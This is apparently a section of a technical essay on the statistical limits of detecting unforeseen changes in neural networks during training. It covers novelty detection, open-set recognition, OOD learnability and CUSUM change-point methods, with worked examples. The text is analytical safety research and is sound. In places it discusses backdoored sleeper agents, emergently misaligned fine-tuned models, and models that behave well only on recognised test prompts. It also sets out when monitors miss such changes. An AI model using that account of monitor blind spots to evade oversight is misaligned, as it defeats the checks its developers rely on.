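More data makes changes easier to detect. Janssen shows that with *n* independent observations, the same limit applies to changes that are smaller by a factor of √*n*. About 2.25 times as many observations therefore make a change of size 2 as easy to detect as a change of size 3 was before. With a large enough sample, a detector can also learn the direction of a change without labels. But extra data reduces only noise that averages out across observations. If harmless networks differ because their training started from different random weights, running more prompts through one network won't make those differences smaller.

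Janssen recommends that statisticians find out which directions their standard tests favour. One of his examples is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is, roughly speaking, most sensitive to shifts of the median, even though it compares the whole observed distribution with the expected one. It still has some power in every direction, and with a large enough sample it will detect any fixed departure. "Low power" in Janssen's sense is therefore relative to a given amount of data, and a change that a test misses may be detectable with a larger sample.

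The bound holds whether or not the favoured directions are relevant to safety. If dangerous changes happen to lie along those directions, the test's weakness elsewhere does no harm, but the team will miss most dangerous changes along the neglected directions until they become large.

### The ugly duckling theorem

Janssen's bound takes the list of measurements as given, but the choice of measurements affects which networks look alike. In 1969 Satosi Watanabe (a different Watanabe from the founder of singular learning theory) proved that if every feature that can be defined counts equally, any two distinguishable things are exactly as similar as any other two. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because by that count the ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

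In a small example, checkpoint A can do long division and translate French, B can only do long division, and C can do neither. On these two skills, A is closer to B than to C, since it differs from B in one and from C in both. If we add every other yes-or-no feature that logic can build from the two skills, such as "has at least one of them" and "has exactly one of them", there are 16 features in all, including one that is true of everything and one that is true of nothing. Any two of the three checkpoints match on exactly 8 of the 16, so A is no longer closer to B than to C. For instance, A and C differ in both skills but match on "has exactly one of them", which is false of both.

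Few people would accept "has exactly one of the two skills" as a feature on a par with the skills themselves. Some philosophers avoid the theorem's odd conclusion by denying that every logical combination is a genuine property. That reply is reasonable, but it still means that similarity requires some features to count for more than others, which is the point that matters for detectors. The theorem doesn't determine where the weights should come from. A researcher might give more weight to long division because it predicts what else a model can do, without considering danger.

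Watanabe (1986) later presented the ugly duckling theorem in *Epistemological Relativity* as one case of a more general theorem that also covers a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In a common version of the puzzle, a thing is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue from that date on. An emerald that stays green stops being grue on that date, so it has changed if we describe it in terms of grue but not if we describe it in terms of green and blue. A change detector likewise needs a vocabulary that defines what counts as staying the same.

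### How coordinates affect anomaly scores

Scoring anomalies by probability does not avoid the need to choose weights. Many anomaly detectors estimate a probability density, which measures how thickly the reference data cluster around each point, and flag the points where it is low. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that these scores depend on the coordinates used to represent the data, even when the density estimate is perfect.

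Suppose a researcher records a number *x* between 0 and 1 for each checkpoint, perhaps the standard deviation of some activation. In the reference set *x* has density 2*x*, which is 0.2 at *x* = 0.1 and 1.8 at *x* = 0.9, so a checkpoint with *x* = 0.1 looks anomalous. If the researcher records the variance, *x*², which contains the same information, the density is 1 everywhere and no checkpoint looks more anomalous than any other. If the researcher records *x*⁴, the density is 50 for the checkpoint with *x* = 0.1 and about 0.6 for one with *x* = 0.9, so the second checkpoint looks anomalous instead.

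A change of coordinates alters density because it stretches some regions, where density falls, and squeezes others, where it rises. For a single variable, the new density is the old one divided by the rate at which the new coordinate changes with the old. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak assumptions, every distribution has an invertible change of coordinates that makes it uniform, as the variance did here. They can also construct coordinates that give each point almost any chosen score by altering only one dimension of the data. A more refined method, which flags points whose log-density is far from the average, also fails in uniform coordinates.

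Neural networks have this kind of freedom. In many networks, a unit outputs zero when its total input is negative and passes a positive input on unchanged. Doubling all the weights and the constant that feed into such a unit, and halving the weights that lead out of it, leaves the network's outputs the same. But it changes the weights, and therefore any density or distance that a detector naively computes from them.

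Le Lan and Dinh conclude that people should state the prior knowledge behind their choice of coordinates. Some choices are better justified than others. If a researcher has good reason to think that equal steps in *x* matter equally, *x* is the better coordinate. Once that coordinate is chosen, the scores have a definite meaning.

Dividing a point's density under one distribution by its density under a second removes the dependence, because the stretching changes both densities by the same factor. Zhang and Wischik defend such likelihood ratios as a principled method of detection in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. But the second distribution stands in for the unfamiliar cases, so someone must choose what those cases are like, even if the choice is as broad as "images in general".

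### When a detector can learn to recognise outsiders

The "OOD" in that title stands for "out-of-distribution". An OOD detector is trained on examples from a reference distribution, then classifies new examples as coming from that distribution or from a different one. The other distribution is unknown, so the task closely resembles looking for unforeseen changes.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can do better than chance against every possible outside distribution. A detector reduces each example to a score, and many different examples get the same score. A different distribution can therefore produce the same scores equally often, in which case the detector flags its examples at the same rate as it flags normal ones. Suppose a detector scores each roll of a die by how probable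 the result is for a fair die. Every roll scores one in six, so a loaded die that always lands on six gets the same scores as a fair one.

This result is a mathematical counterpart to the pairs of changes that give the same signal, and it too does not show how often such pairs occur. It also assumes that the detector judges one example at a time, so it does not rule out detecting a change across many examples, as someone would notice the loaded die after watching twenty rolls.

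Generative models trained on pictures of animals and vehicles have assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of picture they were trained on. Some researchers thought house numbers might really have high density under the training distribution, but in a region so small that samples never come from it. Zhang and colleagues find it more plausible that the models estimated the distribution badly. If the training pictures and house numbers never overlap, a perfect model gives every house number a density of zero, so low density identifies all of them.

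That seems to contradict Le Lan and Dinh's claim that even perfect density models can fail because the two papers make different assumptions. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is above zero everywhere, so anomalies are rare but possible, and a change of coordinates can make rare points look common. No change of coordinates can make a density of zero positive. Density is therefore much more reliable for detecting things that could never occur in the reference set than things that occur there occasionally. A harmful disposition that appears in one out of a thousand ordinary training runs is in the second group, which is harder to detect.

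*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when a detector can learn the task at all. The paper defines the task as learnable for a family of distributions if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error its available rules allow as it receives more reference examples. The algorithm must do so at a guaranteed rate for every reference distribution in the family and every outside distribution paired with it.

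Fang and colleagues show that no algorithm can learn to detect outsiders across all possible pairs of reference and outsider distributions, except in trivial cases. If the same input can come from either distribution, the best verdict on it depends on how common outsiders are, which reference examples don't show. Even without overlap, the task can be unlearnable, because a finite sample leaves many points unseen, and any of them might belong to either distribution. The researchers also give conditions under which the task is learnable, and think these hold in practice for images that differ clearly from the reference images in both subject and style. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

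A detector that only ranks cases has the same difficulty. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar impossibility results for AUROC, a measure of success that depends only on the ranking, in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of the work. A team that wants only a ranked list of suspicious changes, without a verdict on each, therefore still needs assumptions about what the changes may be.

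The assumptions can be quite mild. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show that the task becomes learnable if outsiders always keep at least some fixed distance from the reference distribution. The detector accepts a new point if it lies within that distance of a known reference example and flags it otherwise. It never misses an outsider, and its false alarms become rarer as the collection of examples grows. They also prove that a lack of overlap alone can be insufficient, even if the algorithm may take as many examples as each case requires, which disproves a conjecture by Fang's team.

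Two other assumptions work for distributions that don't overlap. The first is that either the reference density or the outside density varies smoothly. The second is that the reference data fill a region without holes or dents and have a density there. Under the second assumption, nobody can guarantee in advance how many examples will be enough. None of these assumptions describes harm or any particular outsider.

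These assumptions can be false. A network with a backdoor might lie closer to the reference networks than the assumed distance, and the simple method would accept it. Distance also depends on the choice of coordinates and features, so the assumption still relies on the kind of choices that the ugly duckling theorem and the work on densities identified. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and the usual benchmarks have convenient properties. If so, success on those benchmarks is weak evidence that the detectors can find changes in networks, where those properties may be absent.

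### A preference is not yet a description of danger

These results imply that a useful detector must be more sensitive to some changes than to others. They do not establish that it must contain a description of danger, because none of the theorems shows that this preference can come only from ideas about harm. It can also come from at least two other sources.

A network's own geometry can determine which directions a detector favours. In Anthropic's sleeper agents, a detector that used the direction of greatest variation in the activations on coding questions would have picked the right one without any information about backdoors. The difference between two checkpoints' weights can also supply directions to examine.

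A detector can also judge each change against what training usually does. Suppose a team has records of 200 ordinary fine-tuning runs, in which one measurement typically moves by about 1 unit and another by about 0.01. If the detector divides each movement by its usual size, a shift of 0.5 is half the normal amount in the first measurement and 50 times the normal amount in the second. The detector is therefore more sensitive to changes in measurements that normally vary little. Whether harmful changes tend to occur in those measurements has to be tested. A model might become deceptive through shifts in the measurements that vary most from run to run, in which case this detector would be a poor choice.

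Philosophers of science have debated a similar inference, that every learning algorithm must embody values because data alone never settle which general rule to draw from them. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, replies that some arguments for this are too quick, because an algorithm's designers can have reasons that concern only what is likely to be true. He still agrees that other values inevitably enter when people put such reasons into practice. For example, a team that chooses a false-positive rate of 5% over 1% accepts more wasted investigations in return for fewer missed changes. The team must judge how to weigh these two kinds of error, but it can do so without knowing what any of the missed changes would do.

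## Novelty detection and open-set recognition

Novelty detection and open-set recognition are two families of methods for catching things that nobody has described in advance, such as a new kind of card fraud or an insect species missing from a classifier's training data. Novelty detection builds a model of normal data and flags whatever fits it badly. Open-set recognition sorts cases into known classes and labels the rest "none of these". Both are therefore obvious templates for a detector of dangerous learned structure.

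### Scoring distance from normal data

A novelty detector needs a reference set, a list of measurements and a tolerable false-positive rate. It uses the reference set to model what is normal, then scores each new case against that model. The user sets a threshold so that only the tolerable share of normal cases scores above it. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies this idea to the internal processes a language model uses to reach an answer.

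One common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how measurements vary together. Suppose a team takes two measurements, *x* and *y*, of several hundred harmless checkpoints, and rescales them so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The two tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new checkpoint from the centre is then

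*D*² = (*x*² − 1.6*xy* + *y*²) / 0.36,

where 1.6 is twice the correlation and 0.36 is 1 − 0.8².

Suppose checkpoint A has *x* = 2 and *y* = 2, and checkpoint B has *x* = 2 and *y* = −2. Both are about 2.8 units from the centre in ordinary distance, but *D*² is 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4, for A and 14.4/0.36, or 40, for B. If the reference values follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the fraction of normal checkpoints with *D*² above *t* is exp(−*t*/2), so a threshold of about 6 gives a false-positive rate of 5%. The detector therefore flags B but not A. B's individual measurements are no more extreme than A's, but they differ from the centre in opposite directions, which is rare in the reference set.

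The team never had to supply an example of a bad checkpoint, but the method still depends on an assumption about what novel cases are like. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, point out that flagging regions of low density is the best strategy only if novel cases are spread evenly over the region that normal cases occupy. Whether they are spread evenly depends on the coordinates, which is the problem that Le Lan and Dinh identified. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) similarly criticizes detectors that measure distances between a network's features, because the best distance measure depends on the novel data, which the designers don't have. Such detectors also flag inputs with unusual features, so they can miss inputs from a new distribution whose features are ordinary.

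### Open-set recognition and open-space risk

An ordinary classifier has to give every input one of the labels in its training data. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, first formally defined open-set recognition, which removes this restriction. The system trains on examples from a class of interest and some other known classes. In testing, it is also given inputs from classes absent from training, and it must recognise the class of interest and reject everything else.

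In their illustration the class of interest is dogs, and the other known classes are frogs and birds. A standard classifier finds a plane that separates the dogs from the frogs and birds, then labels everything on one side "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training data. A raccoon may well land on that side. Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all known data open space, because there is no good basis there for assigning the label. They define open-space risk as the fraction of the region labelled "dog" that lies in open space:

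*R*(*f*) = ∫<sub>*O*</sub> *f*(*x*) d*x* / ∫<sub>*S*</sub> *f*(*x*) d*x*.

Here *f*(*x*) is 1 where the system answers "dog" and 0 elsewhere, *O* is the open space labelled "dog", and *S* is a large ball containing both *O* and all the dogs in the training data.

Suppose every known dog lies within 2 units of a central point on a two-dimensional plot, and the system answers "dog" anywhere within 5 units. The labelled area is 25π, of which 21π is open space, so the open-space risk is 21/25, or 0.84. Shrinking the radius to 2.5 units reduces the risk to 2.25/6.25, or 0.36, but the system will reject more dogs that look unlike those in the training data. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as minimising the sum of open-space risk and a weighted measure of error on the training data. The designer can choose the weight and decide where open space begins without considering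 harm.

The label "none of the known classes" also doesn't indicate whether a structure is harmful. A catalogue of known circuits might include induction heads and the backdoor from one of Anthropic's sleeper agents. If that backdoor turned up in a new model, the system would label it known, although it is dangerous. The system would have labelled the harmless Fourier method of addition unknown when researchers first found it, and it would give the same label to a new circuit for concealing mistakes. An auditor would still have to judge each unknown structure separately.

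The system may also fail to detect that an input is unknown. A common shortcut is to reject inputs that a classifier is uncertain about. Boult et al. (2019), in *Learning and the Unknown*, object that "uncertain is not unknown", because a classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar input. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which a classifier confidently mistakes a new category for a very similar known one.

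### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that successful open-set detectors mainly respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. The detector they study flags an image as novel when a classifier's highest logit is low. Each logit is the classifier's score for one known class, computed as a weighted sum of feature activations. An object from an unknown class usually contains fewer of the features the network has learned, so fewer features activate and the logits fall.

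In a test with six known and four novel classes, images of known classes strongly activated about ten features on average, and images of novel classes about six. Dietterich and Guyer then trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs and trains, and blurred the objects in the images to find which features depended on them. They used these findings to break down the novelty scores of 857 images of other kinds of object. Features that normally indicate a known object accounted for nearly all the variation in the scores. In the image with the highest novelty score, the missing activity of these features explained about 6.2 points of a 7.5-point drop in the logit.

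The hypothesis also predicted that hiding a familiar object would make it look novel. When the team blurred the known objects, the detector's AUROC fell from 67% to 54%, close to guessing. It further predicted that training on more classes would improve detection, and in a different test, adding 80 classes raised the AUROC from 76% to 89%. This result is weaker support, because the network could also have learned to represent the novel objects themselves from the extra training. But novel images still activated fewer features than known ones afterward, as the hypothesis implies.

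If the hypothesis also holds for detectors that monitor a network's internal structure, they will tend to miss new structures built from familiar parts. For example, fine-tuning might connect the circuit that infers a user's mood to existing circuitry for persuasion. The model could then exploit lonely people, even though every feature involved was active before. Dietterich and Guyer expect the same kind of failure with pictures that contain both a familiar and a novel object, because the familiar object activates its usual features and keeps the highest logit high. A fine-tuned language model keeps most of its old abilities, so a new disposition will nearly always appear alongside familiar features. Conversely, a model that has only lost an old skill might look novel.

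This is an extrapolation from image classifiers, and it doesn't apply to every novelty score. In the worked example above, the Mahalanobis distance picked out checkpoint B because B combined ordinary values in an unusual way. But in Dietterich and Guyer's experiments, the Mahalanobis method had an AUROC of only 60% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and 45% on ImageNette, a ten-class collection, which is worse than guessing. The highest logit reached 88% and 81% on the same tests.

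### How well current detectors perform

Benchmarks for novelty detection usually treat one collection of images as normal and several others as novel. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) explains that the novel collections are customarily divided into "near" and "far". Near collections contain unseen classes that resemble the normal ones in meaning, while far collections differ substantially in content or style, as handwritten digits differ from photographs of animals.

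Near novelty remains hard to detect. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector gets 95% of one group right, either the normal or the novel images, and then report its error rate on the other group. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports such error rates for ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The paper's own method did best, averaging 39% errors, compared with 58% for a simple baseline that uses the classifier's confidence. Its error rate was only 15% on iNaturalist, a far-novelty collection of plants and animals, but 70% on SSB-Hard, a near-novelty collection. A deceptive assistant probably resembles an honest one much more than handwritten digits resemble animals, so the near-novelty figures are more relevant to safety.

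Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tested how much of the improvement from training a detector on novel examples remains when it is tested on a different kind of novelty. They scored each detector twice on the same images, once after training that included other images from the same novel collection and once after training whose only novel images came from the remaining collections. Their baseline used no novel examples and compared an image's Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class with the variation in its distances from all the classes. The table gives average AUROC in per cent, over 11 networks for ImageNet-1k and six for CIFAR-100.

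| Detector | ImageNet-1k, collection seen in training | ImageNet-1k, collection not seen | CIFAR-100, collection seen in training | CIFAR-100, collection not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without novel examples | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| Linear detector using 13 summary measurements | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| Linear detector using all features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

With all the features available, the linear detector gained almost 10 points on ImageNet-1k, but only about a quarter of that gain remained when it was tested on an unseen collection. On CIFAR-100 it was 6 points below the baseline. It had learned to recognise particular collections of images but had learned little about novelty in general.

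Lee and Kang explain the loss geometrically. Each novel collection shifts the average activations away from normal by some distance in some direction. A linear detector trained on one collection measures activations along that collection's direction, while a detector trained on the others measures them along the average of theirs. If *L* is the length of the shift in standard deviations and θ is the angle between the two directions, the second detector separates the collection's images from normal ones by *L*(1 − cos θ) fewer standard deviations than the first. This loss grows from zero when the directions coincide to the full *L* when they are at right angles. Across the ImageNet networks and the detectors tested on them, the rank correlation between predicted and measured losses was 0.97.

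The drop in score on unseen collections also depended on the detector's input. When the input listed an image's distances from every class in a fixed order, the detector could learn that a certain novel collection tends to lie near a certain class, and its score dropped by 8.3 points for ImageNet-1k. When Lee and Kang sorted the distances by size, which removed the information about which class each one belonged to, the score dropped by 3.1 points. By analogy, a team that trains a detector on a few known backdoors should test it on a kind of backdoor left out of the training, because a test on further examples of the same backdoors could make the detector look far better than it is.

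### Learning the novel class from a mixed sample

There is a way to learn what the novel cases look like without either describing them or labelling any. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the researcher has a sample of normal cases and an unlabelled sample that mixes normal and novel ones. Let π be the share of novel cases in the mixture, and let *h*₀, *h*₁ and *h*ₓ be the probability densities of the normal cases, the novel cases and the mixture. Then *h*ₓ = (1 − π)*h*₀ + π*h*₁, and dividing by *h*₀ gives

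*h*ₓ/*h*₀ = (1 − π) + π(*h*₁/*h*₀).

The best possible detector would use the ratio on the right, *h*₁/*h*₀, to separate novel from normal cases, but estimating it directly requires labelled novel cases. The ratio on the left can be estimated from the two available samples alone. As long as π is above zero, the two ratios rise together, so they rank all cases in the same order. A classifier that learns to tell the mixed sample from the normal sample therefore also learns to pick out novel cases.

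Suppose 10% of the mixed sample is novel. One type of case makes up 2% of normal cases and 60% of novel ones, so its share of the mixed sample is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60%, or 7.8%, which is 3.9 times its normal share. Another type makes up 30% of normal cases and 10% of novel ones, so its share falls slightly, to 28%. The researcher can see that the first type is over-represented without knowing what any of the novel cases are.

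This doesn't contradict the proof by Zhang and colleagues that no method is guaranteed to beat chance without assumptions about the novel data. The mixed sample provides information about the novel cases that a detector trained only on normal data lacks. If π is zero, the mixed sample contains no novel cases and the classifier can only guess. Blanchard and colleagues suggest adding a few artificial, evenly spread points to the mixed sample, so that the method falls back on ordinary density scoring when π is zero.

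*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) shows how to choose a threshold on any novelty score so that it catches a required share of novel cases. The user must know the share of novel cases in a mixture of normal and novel cases, or at least an upper limit on it. Suppose the share is 10%, and that 90% of normal cases and 82% of the mixture score below some threshold. Normal cases below the threshold make up 0.9 × 90%, or 81%, of the mixture, so the remaining 1% must be novel cases. That is a tenth of all novel cases, so the threshold catches the other 90%, with a false-positive rate of 10%.

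This calculation is sensitive to small errors. If the 82% should have been 83%, the threshold misses a fifth of the novel cases instead of a tenth. The sample size the guarantee requires therefore grows roughly with the inverse square of the novel share. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, a user who aims to catch 95% of novel cases and wants to be 95% confident of catching at least 90% needs about 315,000 cases in each sample if 10% of the mixture is novel, and about 35 million if 1% is. In practice the method needs far fewer. In a simulation with 10,000 cases in each sample and a target of 98%, it caught 97.5% of novel cases when they made up 10% of the mixture and 93.2% when they made up 1%, with false-positive rates of 8.8% and 6.5% respectively.

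### Comparing two checkpoints

Someone who monitors a training run has earlier and later checkpoints, which is close to what these methods require. The reasoning of Blanchard, Liu and their colleagues applies here, although they were not writing about training runs. A team could give the same 10,000 prompts to an earlier checkpoint A and a later checkpoint B, and train a classifier to tell which checkpoint wrote each answer. People would then read the answers that the classifier most confidently attributes to B. If B usually answers as A would but sometimes behaves in a new way, the new behaviour should appear among these answers.

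This is the best reply so far to the claim that nobody can flag a danger until someone has described it, at least in general terms. The fine-tuned GPT-4o in Betley's experiment gave misaligned answers only some of the time. If its other answers had been just like the original model's, the two sets of answers would have fitted the mixture model exactly. With enough open-ended prompts, a team could have found the answers about enslaving humans without asking any questions about alignment.

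However, the other answers would probably have changed too, because fine-tuning can alter a model's style, the length of its answers and its readiness to write code. Close to 100% of the answers may therefore count as novel, with the harmful ones a small part of them. The team could reduce this problem by comparing the model fine-tuned on insecure code with the control model fine-tuned on secure code, which would exclude changes common to both. To choose that control, someone must suspect that the security flaws matter, but they don't have to foresee how the flaws would affect conversations about husbands.

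Even a well-matched comparison would miss some dangers. If a backdoor responds only to a trigger that none of the prompts contains, B's answers include no novel cases and the classifier cannot learn to detect the backdoor. If checkpoint A already had a harmful skill, the method treats that skill as normal. Liu and colleagues also require future novel cases to come from the same distribution as those in the mixture, and they warn that their guarantee makes no sense against an adversary. A model that recognised test prompts and behaved well on them would violate that requirement. The team also cannot conclude that B is safe because a comparison finds nothing. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a researcher can sometimes be confident that a sample contains novel cases but never that it contains none.

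### New abilities and normal training runs

In many uses of novelty detection, any departure from normal is a reason for concern, as when a bank sees an unusual card payment. But developers train a network to change it, and every useful ability it gains is new compared with the previous checkpoint. A detector that uses that checkpoint as its reference will therefore raise more false alarms the more a training run achieves.

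One remedy is to compare the run with other training runs, so that learning long division at the usual stage counts as normal. But researchers have no agreed reference set of normal runs, and the choice of set can determine whether a checkpoint is flagged. Checkpoint A in the earlier example passed with a *D*² of 4.4 because *x* and *y* usually rise together in that reference set. In a set where the two are uncorrelated, its *D*² would be 8, and it would be flagged at the same threshold of 6. The public checkpoints of Pythia and MultiBERTs could serve as a reference for small language models, but a much larger model trained on new data would differ from them in many ways unrelated to danger.

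Reference runs are also expensive, and a detector needs many of them. Checkpoints from one run share the same data and starting weights, so they aren't independent examples of normal training. Suppose a developer has 20 comparable runs and flags a new one only if its score exceeds all of theirs. A new run of the same kind has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest, so the false-positive rate is almost 5%. The developer can't set a lower rate without more runs or an assumption about how often extreme scores occur.

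Finally, the developer has to establish that the reference runs are harmless. In the insect surveys that Liu and colleagues use as their example, specialists can check that the clean sample contains only the species it should. The equivalent check for trained networks is a search for dangerous structure, including kinds that nobody has described. If the developer skips this search and some reference models share a harmful disposition, the detector will treat that disposition as normal in every later run.

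## Change-point detection and the step from detection to diagnosis

Novelty detection and open-set recognition usually judge cases one at a time. A training run, however, produces measurements in order, and a shift too small to notice in any single checkpoint can become obvious over twenty. Change-point detection uses that order. In its sequential form, a monitor takes readings as they arrive and raises an alarm soon after the process producing them changes. Engineers who use these methods usually also want to know what changed, which is a separate problem with its own requirements.

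### How CUSUM accumulates evidence

The best-known procedure is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page proposed in 1954, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work. The user specifies two probability densities, *f*₀ for readings before the change and *f*₁ for readings after it. Each new reading *x* contributes log(*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)), which is positive if the reading is more probable after the change and negative if it is more probable before. The running total *W* starts at zero and follows the rule

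*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + log(*f*₁(*x*ₜ)/*f*₀(*x*ₜ))).

The procedure raises an alarm when *W* passes a threshold.

Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and a team expects the mean to jump to 1. Each reading *x* then contributes *x* − 0.5 to the total. Readings of 0.3, −0.8, 1.6, 0.9 and 1.3 contribute −0.2, −1.3, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.8. The total can't fall below zero, so it stays there for two readings and then climbs to 1.1, 1.5 and 2.3.

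The reset at zero keeps a long quiet period from delaying detection of a later change. Before the jump, each reading lowers the total by 0.5 on average. Without the reset, 1,000 quiet steps would take the total to about −500, and after the jump it would need another 1,000 steps to get back to zero.

The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and delay. With a threshold of *h*, the average wait for a false alarm is at least exp(*h*) steps, so a threshold of 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, guarantees no more than one false alarm per 1,000 steps on average. After the jump, the total rises by 0.5 per step and reaches this threshold in about 14 steps. By a standard approximation, false alarms at this threshold actually come only about every 6,400 steps, so a team that accepts one every 1,000 steps could lower the threshold to about 5.1 and detect the jump in about 10.

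A team that wanted a guarantee of one false alarm per million steps would need a threshold of 13.8 and would wait about 28 steps to detect a change. Making the guarantee a thousand times stricter therefore only doubles the delay, although *Beyond boundaries* cautions that trying too hard to avoid false alarms leads to long delays.

Detection delay is usually measured by Lorden's criterion, which takes the average delay for the least favourable date of the change and the least favourable readings before it. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) explains that CUSUM minimises this delay among procedures with the same false-alarm rate when the user knows the distributions before and after the change.

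### When the change is not the expected one

Suppose the mean moves to 0.3 instead of 1. Each reading now contributes −0.2 on average, so the total still drifts downward and reaches the threshold only when several high readings happen to fall close together. If the mean moves to −1, each reading contributes −1.5 on average, and in practice the chart will not detect the change. The table gives approximate average delays, in steps, for this chart and for one designed for a new mean of 0.3, with the second chart's threshold set so that both raise a false alarm about every 6,400 steps.

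| True mean after the change | Chart designed for a mean of 1 | Chart designed for a mean of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 260 | 100 |
| −1 | practically never | practically never |

Each chart is faster at finding the change its designer expected. The team could add a chart for downward shifts, but that would roughly double the false alarms. Janssen's bound describes the same tradeoff for tests of fixed samples. Here too, the designer's expectation need not be about harm.

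### Estimating the change from the data

The usual way to relax this expectation is to let the data choose *f*₁. *Nearly second-order asymptotic optimality of sequential change-point detection with one-sample updates* (2017) describes the generalised likelihood ratio, or GLR. For every possible change date, the procedure finds the new mean that best fits the readings since then and uses it to compute the likelihood ratio. It then keeps the largest ratio across all the dates. In the bell-curve example, a run of *n* readings with average *m* scores *nm*²/2. Twenty readings that average either 1 or −1 score 10, and 200 readings that average 0.3 score 9. The procedure therefore responds to shifts in both directions and eventually to small ones. It also estimates when the change occurred and how large it was.

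Because an estimated mean also fits random noise, this flexibility requires a higher threshold to keep the same false-alarm rate. The procedure also has to reconsider every possible change date at each step. Users often limit the search to a window of recent readings, but the best window length depends on the size of the change, as *E-detectors* (2022) points out, and users don't know that size in advance. Over a window of 20 readings, a shift of 0.3 raises the average score only from 0.5 to 1.4, which is far too little to set off a reliable alarm.

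*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) proposes a compromise that takes less computation. It estimates the new parameters from a window of data and puts the estimate into the ordinary CUSUM rule. The window still has to grow as the user demands fewer false alarms, but it can grow more slowly than the GLR's. Adaptive methods of this kind base each estimate only on earlier readings, so a reading never helps choose the hypothesis it is used to test.

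The delay is much longer when a team doesn't know which of many measurements will shift. With 1,000 independent measurements, the GLR has to fit 1,000 new means. At any one candidate date, noise alone gives a score of about 500, with a standard deviation of about 22. A shift of total size 1 adds only 0.5 per step, so the team would wait well over 100 steps for an alarm, compared with about 14 if it had known the direction of the shift.

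Nonparametric methods do not assume that readings follow a bell curve or another known family of distributions. *E-detectors* describes a general way to build them. Suppose a measurement always lies between 0 and 1 and, as long as nothing has changed, its expected value is at most 0.2 whatever the earlier readings were. A simple detector starts with a score of 0. At each step it adds 1 to the score and multiplies the result by 1 + 2(*x* − 0.2), where *x* is the new reading. Without a change, the multiplier averages at most 1, so the score rises by at most 1 per step on average. A monitor that sounds an alarm when the score reaches 1,000 will therefore run for at least 1,000 steps on average before a false alarm. This holds even if the readings depend on one another.

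If the readings rise to 0.6, the multiplier is 1.8, and the score passes 1,000 within 11 steps. If they fall to 0.05, the multiplier is 0.7 and the score settles below 3, so the alarm never sounds. The designer no longer has to know the distribution's shape, but still chose a multiplier that detects only increases.

In all these examples, normal behaviour is also known in advance, either as an exact distribution or as a limit on the average. *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters* (Ross, 2013) deals with the harder case in which the monitor must also estimate the normal parameters from the incoming data. Ross found that an earlier test for this case was too cautious even with many readings, and he proposed a correction that detects changes faster. But the unknown parameters must still stay constant until the change, which is rarely true of measurements taken from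 a network during training.

### Naming a change requires a list

A CUSUM alarm doesn't identify the cause of a change. Igor Nikiforov observed in *A generalized change detection problem* (1995) that statisticians had studied detection extensively but had mostly ignored isolation, determining what kind of change has occurred. He proposed a procedure that does both. Tartakovsky (2021) credits him with showing that a version of CUSUM for several hypotheses is asymptotically optimal, which roughly means that its delay approaches the shortest possible as errors become very rare.

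The user has to supply a distribution for normal operation and one for each of *K* kinds of fault, as Nikiforov's later *Optimal Sequential Change Detection and Isolation* (2002) explains. The procedure returns the time of the alarm and the number of the fault it identifies. It can therefore make an error that ordinary CUSUM can't, called a false isolation, in which it detects a real change but identifies the wrong fault.

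One version of the procedure keeps a separate CUSUM total for each fault. It reports a fault when that fault's total has passed a detection threshold and leads every other total by a set margin. Suppose the normal mean is 0, fault A moves it to 1, and fault B moves it to 1.5. The average evidence per reading is half the squared difference between two means, so it is 0.5 for distinguishing A from normal and 0.125 for distinguishing A from B. With a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 steps and one false isolation per 1,000 changes, Nikiforov's approximate formula gives about 14 steps to detect that something is wrong but about 55 to isolate which fault it is.

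If the mean moves to 3, which is not on the list, the total for A rises by 2.5 per step and the total for B by about 3.4, so the procedure soon reports fault B. If the mean moves to −1, both totals stay near zero and the procedure raises no alarm. Engineers could run a GLR chart alongside to catch unlisted changes, but it could only report them as unknown, as open-set recognition does, because a procedure can name only the changes that someone has listed.

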